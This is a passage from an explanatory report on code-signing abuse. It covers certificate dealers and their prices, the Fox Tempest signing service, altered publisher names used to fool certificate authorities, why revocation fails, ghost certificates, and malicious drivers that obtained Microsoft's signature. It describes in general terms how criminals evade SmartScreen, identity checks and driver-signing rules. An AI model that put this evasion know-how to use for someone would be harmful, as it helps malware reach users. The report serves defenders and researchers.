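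Dealers who were still active charged $350 to $500 for an ordinary certificate, with discounts for bulk orders. An EV certificate cost between $1,600 and $3,000, partly because the dealer had to mail the hardware token that held its key. Forum sales were private, but in August 2017 the busiest dealer opened an online shop, Codesigning Guru, which displayed its stock. Kozák and colleagues wrote a program that read the stock count every five minutes for 104 days. It recorded 41 sales, about 12 a month, worth $16,150 in total. Certificates often sold out within a day of arriving, so the shop could probably have sold more at the same price.

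Much of the demand came from customers trying to get past SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation check. Less experienced customers often didn't understand code signing and only knew that SmartScreen was blocking their malware, so dealers advertised their certificates as a way round it. Codesigning Guru told customers that an ordinary certificate needed some 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless programs on Windows 10 to build a reputation. One dealer did this in advance, charging $800 for a certificate with an established reputation and $400 for one without.

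The dealers might have been lying about where their certificates came from, so Kozák and colleagues looked for the certificates on actual malware. The shop's owner had said his certificates named British companies. Of 145 certificates issued during the observation period and later found on malware, five were from Thawte and named a British publisher. Thawte had issued all five on days when the shop received a new Thawte certificate. There were at most 11 such days out of 104, so a certificate unrelated to the shop would have had about a one-in-ten chance of matching. The companies were young, a few only about a month old when Thawte issued the certificate, and most had little to do with software.

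Five certificates are too few to show the size of the trade. Kozák and colleagues studied a larger collection of malware and measured how soon after issue each certificate had first signed malware. A thief might steal a key at any time in a certificate's life of one to three years, so thefts should be spread fairly evenly, whereas a criminal who buys a certificate has good reason to use it at once. In the largest cluster of connected malware, where most of the publishers were Russian or Ukrainian, about 60% of the certificates had signed malware within a month of issue. This early peak was smaller in the rest of the collection, where stolen keys seem to have remained more important.

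### Signing as a service

Kozák and colleagues expected to find services that would sign a customer's malware without handing over a certificate, but found none in operation. Such a service existed by May 2025. Microsoft, which calls its operators Fox Tempest, announced in May 2026 that it had disrupted them. Customers uploaded malicious files to the website signspace[.]cloud, and Fox Tempest signed them. From February 2026, customers instead logged in to a virtual machine that already contained the signing script.

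Fox Tempest's certificates came from Microsoft's Artifact Signing, a cloud service that checks a developer's identity and issues certificates valid for only 72 hours. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen certificate, but Fox Tempest could keep requesting new ones, and obtained more than 1,000. Microsoft's security researchers think it "very likely" that the operators passed the identity checks with stolen American and Canadian identities. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest*, which announced the company's lawsuit against the group, describes hundreds of fraudulent accounts that used a mix of invented identities and impersonated organizations.

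Fox Tempest's customers included ransomware gangs. One gang, Vanilla Tempest, had a fake Microsoft Teams installer signed, then bought ads that led people searching for Teams to a fraudulent download page. The installer opened a backdoor, and in some cases the gang then encrypted the victim's files.

Zhao and colleagues found, in data ending in 2024, that Microsoft's certificates appeared on malware much less often than its share of legitimate software would suggest. They took this as a sign that Microsoft might be good at preventing abuse. Within months of the end of the data, criminals were obtaining its certificates in bulk, so a CA's low abuse rate may mean only that nobody has yet found an easy way to deceive it.

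### One applicant under many names

Setting up a company or stealing an identity takes effort, so criminals try to get more than one certificate out of each. Industry rules forbid a CA from issuing another certificate to anyone it knows has deliberately signed malware, but the CA has to recognize the applicant, and a small change in the name can be enough to prevent this. Kozák and colleagues found certificates for Ltd "Vet Faktor", for "OOO, Vet Faktor" and for LLC "VET FAKTOR" (OOO is the Russian abbreviation for a limited company). When they ignored punctuation, capitalization and company type, 37% of the publisher names in their collection matched at least one other.

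Zhao and colleagues compared names using GPT-4, a language model that could also recognize translated names and lookalike letters, and checked its answers by hand on 300 pairs. They found altered names on 5,999 of the 23,252 public-CA certificates, about 26%. Some applicants had replaced the capital I in "SOLUTIONS" with a lowercase L, which looks the same in many typefaces. Twenty certificates contained a character that looks like an ordinary space but that computers treat as different.

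These totals probably overstate the deception. About 70% of the alterations changed only capitalization or the abbreviation for the company type, which could easily vary between an honest firm's renewals. The matches can also include several certificates stolen from one victim. Lookalike letters and special spaces are much harder to explain innocently, but lookalike letters made up only about 5% of the alterations.

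After antivirus engines detected malware from one group in June 2021, the CA Sectigo revoked the group's first two certificates. It then issued the same group 16 more, under fake identities that used only three slightly different names. In another case, 251 certificates in 89 names from 26 countries shared a single key, and every program signed with them belonged to InstallCore, an adware business. Zhao and colleagues infer that InstallCore applied for certificates on behalf of its customers and signed their programs for them, which would mean that the customers named on the certificates never held the key.

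CAs also depend on the accuracy of the records they consult. Zhao and colleagues found that the invented identities in their sample came most often from Russia, Armenia and Vietnam, although Armenia ranks only 85th for legitimate publishers. They suspect that public company records are less trustworthy in some countries than in others. The ranking is based on at most 125 certificates, so the order could easily be due to chance.

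### Key theft or purchased identity?

Kim and colleagues attributed 65% of the certificates in their study to stolen keys, while Kozák and colleagues concluded that by 2017 key theft had become secondary to buying certificates from dealers. Both may be right, because they studied different periods. The malware in the earlier study was signed between 2003 and 2014, and three of the four dealers in the later study joined their forums in 2016 or 2017.

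The method may also explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues inferred that a certificate was stolen when it had signed both harmless programs and malware. Kozák and colleagues object that criminals now sign harmless programs on purpose to build a reputation with SmartScreen, so a purchased certificate can look exactly like a stolen one. The objection is weaker for the older malware, because Windows only later began to apply SmartScreen to everything a user downloaded, and because several publishers had confirmed that the certificates were theirs. But if the 2017 study were repeated on new malware, the results would not be directly comparable.

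In Zhao and colleagues' set of 602 certificates, whether fraudulent identities or stolen keys look more common depends on whether one counts certificates or the files signed with them. Fraudulent identities account for 318 certificates and stolen keys for 284. But stolen keys account for 21,991 signed files, against about 4,500 for fraudulent identities. Counting only malware, the gap narrows to about 7,000 files against 4,000.

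Collections of detected malware probably underrepresent stolen keys, because malware signed with them takes longer to detect and is therefore more likely to be missing. In Zhao and colleagues' data, malware signed with a stolen key was first detected on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing. The average was 25 days when the attacker had impersonated a real company or person to get the certificate, and 39 days when the attacker had invented an identity. One likely reason for the longer delay is that a stolen key already has a good reputation. In 78% of cases the rightful owner kept signing harmless programs with the key after the theft, which suggests that many victims hadn't noticed. The bias in the collections would be worst for espionage, where an attacker may use a stolen key against only a handful of targets.

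For ordinary criminal malware, purchased or fraudulent identities have probably been the main source of valid signatures since about 2017. The timing of first use, the dealers' sales and the Fox Tempest case all support this, and none of them depends on the CAs' reason codes. Fox Tempest's 1,000 certificates aren't directly comparable with the 284 stolen keys, because its certificates expired after three days and had to be replaced constantly. The hundreds of fraudulent accounts are a better measure of how often the group deceived Microsoft.

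The rule that keys must be kept in hardware helps as little against purchased certificates as it did in the DigiCert theft, because the EV certificate dealers mailed the token to the customer.

### What the price shows

Criminals pay dealers for valid signatures, which they would not do if the signatures were easy to get. The large majority of signed malware has only a copied or broken signature. Both facts are evidence that CAs' checks and Windows' warnings hinder criminals.

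That cost was low for an ordinary certificate. In 2015, Kotzias and colleagues listed the CAs' own prices for a one-year certificate as $172 from Comodo and $299 from Thawte. Two years later, Codesigning Guru sold Comodo certificates for $350 and Thawte certificates for $500. A criminal thus paid roughly $200 more than an honest developer for a certificate in somebody else's name. The dealer who offered certificates with an established SmartScreen reputation charged an extra $400 for it, so his customers valued that reputation about twice as much as getting past the CA's identity check.

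The cost per file falls when a certificate's owner signs many files with it. Kotzias and colleagues estimated that Firseria had spent $12,734 on certificates, or 30 cents for each of its 42,711 signed files. OutBrowse paid about $5 a file. Criminals still try to limit what they spend. Certificates cost less per year when bought for two or three years, but 84% of the fraudulently obtained certificates in Zhao and colleagues' sample ran for one year, compared with 29% of those on legitimate software. There is little point in paying for a second year if the CA may revoke the certificate in the first.

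Fox Tempest charged much more, between $5,000 and $9,000 according to Microsoft, and customers who paid more moved up the queue. These prices are not directly comparable with those from 2017, because Fox Tempest sold access to a signing service rather than a single certificate, and its customers included ransomware gangs who could afford more than the beginners on the forums. The increase therefore doesn't show that signing became ten or twenty times harder. Stricter identity checks raise a dealer's costs and therefore the price, but the price also rises when a signature becomes more useful to the buyer, and the two causes are hard to separate. Microsoft treats the fee mainly as a sign of the service's value, and contrasts it with RedVDS, a criminal hosting service that cost as little as $24 a month.

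A price of a few thousand dollars may well stop a teenager with a downloaded trojan, but it won't stop a gang that expects a large ransom. A higher list price is not a defence in itself, either. Zhao and colleagues compared the prices of ten CAs with the number of abused certificates each had issued and found no significant relationship, although ten CAs are too few to reveal a modest one. Criminals can also change issuers. When Microsoft began closing accounts and revoking certificates, Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another code-signing service.

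## Why revoking a certificate often fails to stop the malware

Once criminals have put a valid signature on malware, the main remedy is to revoke the certificate behind it. This works only if five steps all succeed. Somebody has to notice that the certificate was used to sign malware and tell the CA. The CA has to decide to act, choose an effective revocation date from which the certificate's signatures are no longer valid, and publish the revocation. Each user's computer then has to fetch the revocation and enforce it.

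### Which files a revocation reaches

Suppose a thief steals the bookkeeping company's signing key on 1 March, six months after the CA issued the certificate. The thief signs one malicious program on 10 March and another on 5 April. The company signed a release of its own software on 20 January and, unaware of the theft, signs another on 20 March. All four files have timestamps. An antivirus company finds and reports the malicious program signed on 5 April, and on 20 April the CA publishes a revocation backdated to 1 April.

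Before 20 April, all four files pass. Afterwards, Windows compares each timestamp with the effective revocation date. If the publisher or thief signed a file at time *t*, while the certificate was in force, and the revocation takes effect from time *r*, the signature remains valid when *t* < *r*. The malware of 5 April therefore fails, but the malware of 10 March still validates. Other choices of *r* would have had these results:

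| File | Effective from 1 April | Effective from 1 March | Effective from the certificate's first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest release, 20 January | valid | valid | invalid |
| Malware, 10 March | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Honest release, 20 March | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Malware, 5 April | invalid | invalid | invalid |

The date of the theft would have been the best revocation date, but the CA didn't know it and had seen only a file from April. A "hard" revocation takes effect from the certificate's first day, so the CA doesn't have to guess when the theft happened. It invalidates everything the thief signed, including files that nobody has found yet. It also invalidates all the company's legitimate releases, which the company must sign again with a new certificate and persuade its customers to reinstall. A "soft" revocation takes effect from a later date and leaves releases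 signed before then valid.

Under the same rule, a timestamped signature can outlive a certificate valid for only 72 hours, like those Fox Tempest obtained from Microsoft. If the certificate runs from Monday noon to Thursday noon, malware signed and timestamped on Tuesday will still validate a year later, because Windows checks whether the certificate was in force at the time of signing. The expiry stops the criminal from signing new files after Thursday, but to invalidate Tuesday's file, the CA still has to revoke the expired certificate.

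Reports about short-lived certificates will nearly always arrive after the certificates expire. The industry's rules were slow to allow for this, and CA/Browser Forum minutes (2023) mention a loophole, still open at the time, for reports about expired certificates. But hard revocation does less harm when certificates are short-lived, because an honest publisher loses at most three days of releases. The limit for ordinary certificates has also fallen, though less sharply, from 39 months to 460 days, according to GlobalSign's *Following new CA/B Forum vote, businesses must prepare* (2026).

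### Noticing the abuse

The most thorough study of the whole process is by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*. A revocation list gives each certificate's effective revocation date but not the day on which the CA added it to the list, so nobody can measure the delay from a single copy. The researchers therefore downloaded the lists every day for five months, and combined the results with six other datasets:

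| Dataset | What they used it for |
|---|---|
| 145,582 certificates, taken from 965,114 signatures | How CAs choose effective dates, and which certificates lack an address for checking revocation |
| 215 revocation lists and 131 OCSP addresses named in those certificates | Errors in the lists |
| Daily record of 2,617 newly revoked certificates, April to September 2017 | When each revocation became public |
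| Symantec's records from 10.9 million computers | Malware that stayed valid after revocation |
| Newer Symantec records of files signed with the 2,617 certificates | How many abused certificates go unnoticed, and for how long |
| VirusTotal's scan reports | Which files were malware, when someone signed them and when they first appeared |
| A month of attempts to reach the lists and OCSP servers | Whether computers could obtain the notices |

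Kim and colleagues estimated how many abused certificates nobody had noticed by using a method from ecology. Suppose a biologist tags 100 fish from a lake, releases them, and later catches 50, of which 10 have tags. The first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds around 500 fish. The general formula is *N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*p*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *p* is the number of fish in both. Kim and colleagues used Symantec's records as one catch and VirusTotal's as the other. They estimated that between about 1,000 and 1,800 certificates that had signed malware were awaiting revocation at any time. On average, this was 2.74 times the number found in the two sources combined, so roughly 63% were missing from both.

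The method assumes the two catches are independent. The researchers point out that antivirus companies share samples, which raises *p* and makes the estimate of *N* too low. However, their Symantec data covered only certificates that a CA had revoked by the end of the study. Symantec may well have seen malware signed with other certificates, so 63% could exaggerate how much the company had missed.

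CAs detect little of this misuse themselves. Sectigo's *The what when and why of revoking certificate signed malware* explains that the CA relies on third parties such as VirusTotal, because a certificate's owner may not know about the misuse. Kim and colleagues proposed a public log in which CAs would record every certificate they issue and publishers would record the hash of every program they sign. An owner could then spot a signature it hadn't made, and the CA would have a date for the first such signature. Eight years later, when Zhao and colleagues made a similar recommendation, no such log was in general use for Windows programs.

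### Deciding to act

For 254 of the newly revoked certificates, Kim and colleagues could compare the revocation date with the date malware signed with the certificate first reached VirusTotal. The delay ranged from one day to 1,553 days. CAs revoked half of these certificates within 38 days, but a minority of very late revocations raised the average to 171 days.

These figures exclude certificates that no CA ever revoked. The 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras included them and estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after first signing malware. But it had to approximate when revocations became public.

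It is hard to tell how much of the delay was the CAs' fault, because it was measured from when a file arrived at VirusTotal, not from when somebody reported it to the CA. The rules at the time gave a CA seven days after a report to revoke the certificate, so a CA that met this deadline could still appear in the data with a delay of several months if nobody had reported the problem sooner.

CAs have reason to hesitate even after a report, because the certificate may belong to an honest company. Under the procedure that members of the CA/Browser Forum (2022) described in December 2022, the CA first contacted the publisher. If the publisher answered within 72 hours, the CA could assess what a revocation would break. If not, the CA had to revoke within 24 hours. In any case, it could take no longer than seven days. The delay protects the honest company's customers but also gives a criminal who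 holds the certificate more time to use it.

A single report can lead a CA to several certificates. According to CA/Browser Forum minutes (2025), CAs search their own account records, which outsiders can't see, for other certificates with the same subscriber or contact details. But they don't always find them. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that seemed to belong to the same holder, and found 315 groups in which some malware-signing certificates had been revoked and others had not. Sectigo eventually revoked only about half of the 16 certificates it had issued to the group that kept changing its name. Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to the 20 CAs with the largest number of abused certificates, and three had confirmed the abuse and revoked certificates by the time the paper appeared.

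### Choosing the date

At the 2022 meeting, Forum members called choosing the effective date the critical part of revocation. They wanted evidence of when the abuse began, and worried that revoking a certificate from the day it was issued would affect every driver the publisher had signed. According to the Forum's 2023 minutes, the internet standard for revocation lists doesn't allow a revocation to be dated before the day it is published, but such backdating is an important tool for code signing.

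In 2017, 83% of the 5,410 revocations that Kim and colleagues found in their certificate collection were soft. In 132 cases, the revocation's effective date fell after the certificate had expired, so the revocation invalidated no properly timestamped file.

Among 891 softly revoked certificates with available data on signed files, 45 (5.1%) had an effective date later than the first malware signature, which left 250 malicious files valid. These dates were between one day and 1,019 days too late. The paper's summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files, without explaining the difference.

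Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate. Of 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware, 322 (24%) had an effective revocation date set too late, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. The two rates have different denominators. Kim and colleagues divided by all the softly revoked certificates they could match to files, including many that had probably never signed malware, while Zhao and colleagues counted only certificates that had signed it.

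The overall error rate in Zhao and colleagues' data understates how often soft revocation fails. CAs had revoked 941 of the 1,354 certificates hard, and a hard revocation can't be dated too late, so all 322 errors must be among the 413 soft revocations. Soft revocation therefore missed some known malware in 78% of cases. A CA that picks a date from the samples it has seen will usually pick one that is too late, because somebody later finds an older sample.

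Kotzias and colleagues proposed hard revocations in 2015 because malware could still validate after its certificate was revoked. Zhao and colleagues found that CAs now use them in about 96% of fraud cases, as DigiCert did in April 2026. The decision is harder when a key is stolen, because any revocation date the CA chooses will harm someone.

### Publishing the notice

A CA must keep publishing a revocation as long as anyone might run the signed file, which can be decades after the certificate expires. Kim and colleagues found that many didn't. In their collection, 788 certificates contained no address where a computer could check for revocation. Thawte had issued most of these before 2003, but one dated from 2014. Thirteen revocation lists were never reachable during the study, and 57 were never updated.

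Ten CAs had removed a total of 278 certificates from their revocation lists. One said its system deleted certificates when they expired, which would be reasonable for websites, where an expired certificate is useless. It fixed this after the researchers wrote to it.

In another case, a company that resold certificates had stopped doing so and let the web address of its revocation list lapse. A domain dealer had bought the address and was offering it for sale. Kim and colleagues feared that a buyer might revoke all of the certificates or none of them. Revoking them all seems unlikely, because a revocation list needs the CA's signature, but a buyer could easily keep the list offline.

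Most of these failures affected few certificates. Zhao and colleagues later failed to download 122 revocation lists, usually because the CA no longer provided them, but the lists they obtained covered 97% of the abused certificates in their collection. Publishing failures therefore explain only a small part of why malware stays valid.

### What Windows does with the notice

Under the industry's rules, a program should count as unsigned if the computer can't check for revocation. In 2018, Windows instead treated the certificate as valid if it got no answer, a policy known as soft-fail. Kim and colleagues tested this on Windows 7 and Windows 10 with programs whose certificates had no revocation address. A user who opened the certificate's details could read that Windows had been unable to check for revocation, but the prompt on running the program looked normal.

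Soft-fail is reasonable because a computer may be offline, and a stricter rule would make every network fault trigger a warning about legitimate software. But Windows treats a server that has closed permanently the same as one that is briefly unreachable. Kim and colleagues recommended the stricter rule despite the false warnings it would cause.

They also found 19 certificates, issued by Go Daddy and its affiliate Starfield, that were on the CA's revocation list but that its OCSP server reported as good. Windows checked the OCSP server first and did not then check the list, so it accepted malware signed with these revoked certificates.

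Even if Windows obtains the revocation notice, it only treats the program as unsigned, according to Kim and colleagues. The antivirus company Avast points out that users often ignore the resulting warning. Drivers follow different rules, and some load despite a revocation.

### Ghost certificates

A CA can no longer revoke some abused certificates, even if it wants to. Zhao and colleagues call these ghost certificates. They exist because a CA normally signs a publisher's certificate with an intermediate certificate rather than its root, and the intermediate certificate also has an expiry date.

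Suppose a CA's intermediate certificate runs from 2010 to 2020. In 2016 the CA uses it to issue a certificate to a publisher, and in 2017 a criminal signs malware with the publisher's key and timestamps it. Both certificates then expire, but the malware's signature stays valid because both were in force in 2017. In 2023 somebody reports the malware, and the CA must publish a revocation notice, signed so that nobody can forge it. By default, Windows accepts the notice only if it is signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. That intermediate certificate expired in 2020, and a European standard that some CAs follow requires them to destroy the key when the certificate expires. A CA that has done so can't produce a notice that Windows will accept, so Windows goes on accepting the malware.

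Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions for a ghost certificate. In 3,545 cases the issuer's certificate had expired, in 35 cases a CA had revoked the issuer's certificate, and in 411 cases the CA had closed down, as StartCom did. Some certificates fall into more than one group. Zhao and colleagues inferred this from the revocation lists and did not test each certificate with its CA. But a leading CA confirmed that it could not revoke some of the certificates they reported, because the issuing certificate had expired.

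One ghost certificate, issued in 2016, was used to sign more than 60 harmless programs before it was used on malware. Shortly before it expired, it was used to sign a sample that Zhao and colleagues link to the espionage group APT27. Windows blocks that file, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passed the signature check when the researchers tested it.

Zhao and colleagues attribute ghost certificates to a design flaw rather than to negligence by the CAs. This seems right about the mechanism, but a CA can revoke a certificate until its issuer's certificate expires, which often gives it years to act. Many ghosts are therefore also cases that nobody noticed or acted on in time. The other 5,936 unrevoked certificates didn't meet the conditions for a ghost certificate, so something else must explain why they weren't revoked.

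The number of ghosts will grow as more intermediate certificates expire. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CAs sign revocation notices with a separate certificate, which they could renew, and that Microsoft, whose help the CAs need, change Windows to accept notices signed this way.

### How much signed malware still passes

By the end of the study by Zhao and colleagues, CAs had revoked 2,072 (17.56%) of the 11,797 certificates issued by public CAs and used to sign malware. In their test, Microsoft's signature checker still accepted 91,346 (40%) of the 228,206 malware files signed with those certificates.

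Revocation explains at most 49,830 of the failures in the remaining 60%, because only that many files had revoked certificates. At least 87,000 other files failed with unrevoked certificates, and the only other failure the checker returned for such files was that a certificate was outside its validity period. Presumably the criminals had not added a timestamp, so the signatures lapsed with the certificates. Expiry has therefore invalidated more of these signatures than revocation has. It probably protected few people, since certificates expire a year or more after issue, when most malware has already done its damage.

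For the same reason, the count of 91,346 files doesn't measure the current danger. Antivirus engines already detect every one of them, and many are years old. The files are most dangerous on computers that trust a valid signature without further checks, as those of Bit9's customers did.

The 2017 study found that CAs had revoked 27 of 111 abused certificates, or 24%. All 111 had expired by then, but timestamped files signed with the other 84 might still be valid, as Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* noted, quoting the study. Zhao and colleagues correctly describe their own rate of 17.56% as lower, but this doesn't show that CAs have become worse.

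A sample of 111 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, more than the difference between the two rates. Files also needed far fewer antivirus detections to count as malicious in the 2026 study, so its sample includes many that a CA could reasonably have doubted were malicious. The sample includes nearly two decades of older certificates as well, some of which CAs can no longer revoke. Zhao and colleagues found that revocations were concentrated among certificates issued after 2019, which suggests that CAs have, if anything, become more active.

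### Whether CAs should police malware

Some people think that CAs should not revoke certificates for malware. zkSecurity's listing of cryptography news describes one essay, without naming its author, as explaining why the certificate system "was never meant to be a software cop". On this view, the CA vouches only for the publisher's name and has to rely on someone else to determine that a program is malicious.

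Sometimes the program whose certificate is revoked is not malware. In Slashdot's *What To Do When Your Certificate Authority Suddenly Revokes Your Cert?*, a software publisher described how a revocation had stopped customers from launching its program. One reader pointed out that a virus scanner had flagged the program by mistake. An antivirus company can correct such a mistake with an update that releases the one file, but revoking a certificate also disables other programs signed with it, and the publisher needs a new certificate to sign them again.

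Revocation is also imprecise when the malware is real. *HP accidentally signs malware, will revoke certificate* (Mitchell, 2014) quotes the programmer Theodore Ts'o, who observed that a CA can revoke a certificate but a publisher has no comparable list for withdrawing its signature from a single file. Another participant replied that Microsoft had long had such a mechanism for ActiveX controls but had never extended it to other programs. Designers of a system for withdrawing agent tools likewise need to decide whether to withdraw one tool or everything its publisher has signed.

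Revocation is even less suited to cases where attackers misuse an honest company's signed software without modifying it. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* describes attackers who use legitimate signed products to load their malware, without stealing a key or deceiving a CA. The certificate is still accurate, and revoking it would mainly hurt the vendor's customers.

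The best argument for having CAs revoke these certificates is that most of the revocations are about a false identity rather than the software. If a thief has the key, or a criminal obtained the certificate in another company's name, the certificate does not identify who is signing. The CA charged for making that identification, so it should withdraw it when it turns out to be false. The malware is only how the CA learns of the problem. The CA is also the only party that can trace the applicant's other certificates through its account records. The security company Red Canary also argues that reporting certificates to CAs makes attackers buy new ones and sign their malware again.

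The two sides disagree mainly about publishers who use their real identities but whose own programs somebody considers malicious. Makers of potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) are the usual example. The critics have the stronger case here, because the certificate correctly identifies the publisher and the dispute is over the program. Microsoft or an antivirus company can examine the program, block only that program, and reverse the decision quickly. The industry's rules nevertheless require revocation for signing malicious code, whoever the signer is.

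Leaving the whole job to platforms and antivirus companies would also cause problems. In May 2026, Microsoft Defender wrongly removed some DigiCert certificates from customers' computers, and DigiCert had to reassure those customers. Blocking individual files also lets through anything else the same criminal has signed, as with the APT27 certificate. AAVAR's *Industry Certificate Blocking List?*, a 2024 talk for antivirus researchers, suggested that security companies might share a list of bad certificates. Such a list would work even on ghost certificates because it wouldn't need the CA's signature, but it would protect only computers whose security software used it.

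## What happened when platform owners controlled signing: drivers and mobile apps

Microsoft decides which drivers Windows will load and Apple decides which apps an iPhone will run, and users normally can't override these decisions. Microsoft, Apple and Google tightened their rules at known dates, so we can examine what attackers did next.

### Why drivers have stricter rules

Drivers, which usually operate hardware, run in the core of Windows, called the kernel. Windows keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel because code running there controls the whole computer. Such code can hide files from antivirus software, shut that software down, or bring malware back after a restart. Malware that hides itself this way is called a rootkit. *Old certificate, new signature*, by Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, adds that analysts must study malicious drivers largely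 by hand because their automated test environments can't observe everything a driver does.

An attacker normally needs administrator rights to install a driver, so he has already broken into the computer by then. Driver signing can still stop him from disabling the software that might catch him. If it works, it should do more to speed up the discovery of infections than to reduce the number of infected computers.

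### From accredited CAs to Microsoft alone

In 2007, Microsoft began refusing unsigned drivers on the 64-bit version of Windows Vista. The 32-bit version still accepted them so that older hardware would keep working. According to Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe*, a study by Avast's researchers, Microsoft lacked the capacity to sign every driver itself. Microsoft therefore accredited several CAs to issue driver certificates, an arrangement known as cross-signing. Microsoft later concluded, in Waxman's (2026) *Advancing Windows driver security*, that the CAs had vetted publishers with varying care, that nobody had vouched for the security of the code, and that publishers had to guard their own signing keys, which led to thefts.

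In 2015 Microsoft announced that new drivers for Windows 10 would need Microsoft's own signature. Microsoft (2016) later admitted that this had remained "only a policy statement" and said that Windows 10 version 1607 would enforce it. To get the signature, a publisher opens an account, registers an EV certificate to the account and submits the driver. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and signs it with a key that Microsoft holds.

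| Date | Stricter rule | What Windows still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 64-bit Windows requires a signature on drivers | Certificates from any accredited CA |
| 2016 | New drivers need Microsoft's signature | Cross-signed drivers on upgraded PCs, on PCs with Secure Boot off, or with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015 |
| 2021 | Microsoft ends cross-signing and becomes the sole signer of new drivers | Existing cross-signed drivers, under the earlier exceptions |
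| April 2026 | Windows stops trusting cross-signed drivers by default | Drivers on an allow list, and all cross-signed drivers on PCs still under evaluation |

Secure Boot checks that a computer loads only trusted software when it starts. The exceptions protected customers with old hardware. A printer bought in 2012 is useless if Windows rejects its driver, and the manufacturer may no longer exist to submit a new one.

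### Old certificates on new malware

The exception covered drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, but Windows could not reliably tell how old a driver was. Someone with an old signing key could therefore write a driver in 2022, sign it with a false date, and get Windows to load it.

In early 2022, the extortion group LAPSUS$ published files stolen from NVIDIA, including two code-signing certificates with their keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows makes an exception for drivers and accepts expired certificates. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*, both qualified for this exception, one by only two days. Malware signed with them appeared a day after the leak. Microsoft could have blocked the certificates on every computer, but that might have disabled genuine NVIDIA drivers too. A Microsoft security executive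 posted advice on how administrators could restrict which NVIDIA drivers their computers loaded.

The NVIDIA leak was a small part of the problem. In 2023, Cisco Talos reported that attackers had used the exception to deploy thousands of malicious drivers. They falsified the signing date with free tools that had been public since 2018 and 2019. Talos also found a file on the code-sharing site GitHub containing more than a dozen expired certificates with their keys. Some came from a 2015 leak at Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. Makers of cheating software for games used the same tools, and one user re-signed a pirated program after removing its copy protection.

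Cisco Talos examined 300 drivers with traces of one tool. About half had no language setting, and 71% of the rest were set to simplified Chinese. The researchers suspected that language barriers had kept the technique from spreading further. Microsoft blocked every certificate they listed but left the exception in place, so another leaked key of the right age could still work.

### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

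Microsoft's own signature was supposed to be harder to get. In June 2021, an alert at the German antivirus company G DATA flagged a driver called Netfilter. The company at first suspected a false alarm because Microsoft had signed the driver, but it turned out to be a rootkit (G DATA, *Microsoft signed a malicious Netfilter rootkit*, 2021).

According to Microsoft's *Investigating and mitigating malicious drivers* (2021), somebody got the driver signed by submitting it through the normal certification programme, not by stealing Microsoft's key. The driver let players in China fake their location in online games, and perhaps take over other players' accounts. Microsoft suspended the submitter's account and promised to refine its checks. Four months later, the security company Bitdefender disclosed FiveSys, another rootkit that had passed through the programme and targeted online gamers.

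The next known cases involved more serious criminals. In October 2022, the security companies SentinelOne, Mandiant and Sophos told Microsoft that attackers were using signed drivers to shut down security software. SentinelOne's *Driving Through Defenses* reports intrusions at telecommunications, outsourcing and financial companies. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a failed attempt and links the program that installed the driver to attackers who had used the Cuba ransomware. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malware in signed Microsoft drivers*, Microsoft found that several developer accounts had submitted malicious drivers.

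Mandiant found that the drivers had gone through attestation, a simpler procedure in which the publisher vouches for a driver without submitting the full test results. Microsoft had still required an EV certificate from each publisher, so the attackers needed an identity that would satisfy a certificate authority. Dealers had been selling such identities for years.

Microsoft again suspended the accounts. In July 2023, it issued a very similar advisory about more developer accounts (Microsoft, 2023). Trend Micro believes that one of the drivers reported to Microsoft that summer came from the group behind FiveSys (*Hunting for a new stealthy universal rootkit loader*). If so, the group had obtained Microsoft's signature again less than two years after its first rootkit became public. The signed driver's main job was to download more drivers and load them directly into memory. This bypassed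 the signature check, so Microsoft could scan only the driver it had received for signing.

Trend Micro's researchers, like G DATA's, at first mistook the detection for a false alarm because of Microsoft's signature. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but they suggest a drawback of strict signing. The more trustworthy signatures usually are, the longer defenders may hesitate to act on a warning about a signed file.

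These cases also show only the failures of Microsoft's review, because security companies see the malicious drivers that Microsoft approved but not the ones it rejected. Without knowing how many it rejected, we can't tell whether Microsoft caught nearly all malicious submissions or only the clumsy ones.

### Revoked certificates in the kernel

Windows loads some drivers during startup, before it has a network connection to check whether their certificates have been revoked. DirtyMoe, malware that uses infected computers to mine cryptocurrency and attack websites, exploited this. Its developers signed its rootkit with certificates that CAs had already revoked, and Windows loaded it anyway.

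Avast's researchers tested whether a revocation list already stored on the computer would block DirtyMoe's driver. They imported the list that covered the driver's certificate, installed the driver and restarted the machine, but the driver was still active. They concluded that the kernel probably doesn't consult revocation lists, though they had tested only one driver. If so, the effective revocation date a CA chooses would make no difference. For one of the three certificates that Gen Digital examined, the CA had set that date one second after the certificate became valid, the strictest revocation possible, and drivers signed with it could still load.

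Another of the certificates belonged to a Shanghai software company. Its CA revoked it in April 2011, less than four weeks after it became valid. Over the eight years to 2021, Avast counted about 10,500 detections of files signed with it, three quarters of them drivers, and the number was rising. The other two certificates accounted for only 124 and 166 detections. Criminals were still benefiting from the Shanghai company's certificate ten years after its revocation, though these figures come only from Avast's customers and don't show how many computers were infected worldwide.

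### Honest drivers with flaws

Attackers can also get into the kernel without their own certificate. They take a legitimate manufacturer's driver with a known security flaw, install it on the victim's computer, and use the flaw to gain control of the kernel. Microsoft may have tested the driver and correctly found no malware in it.

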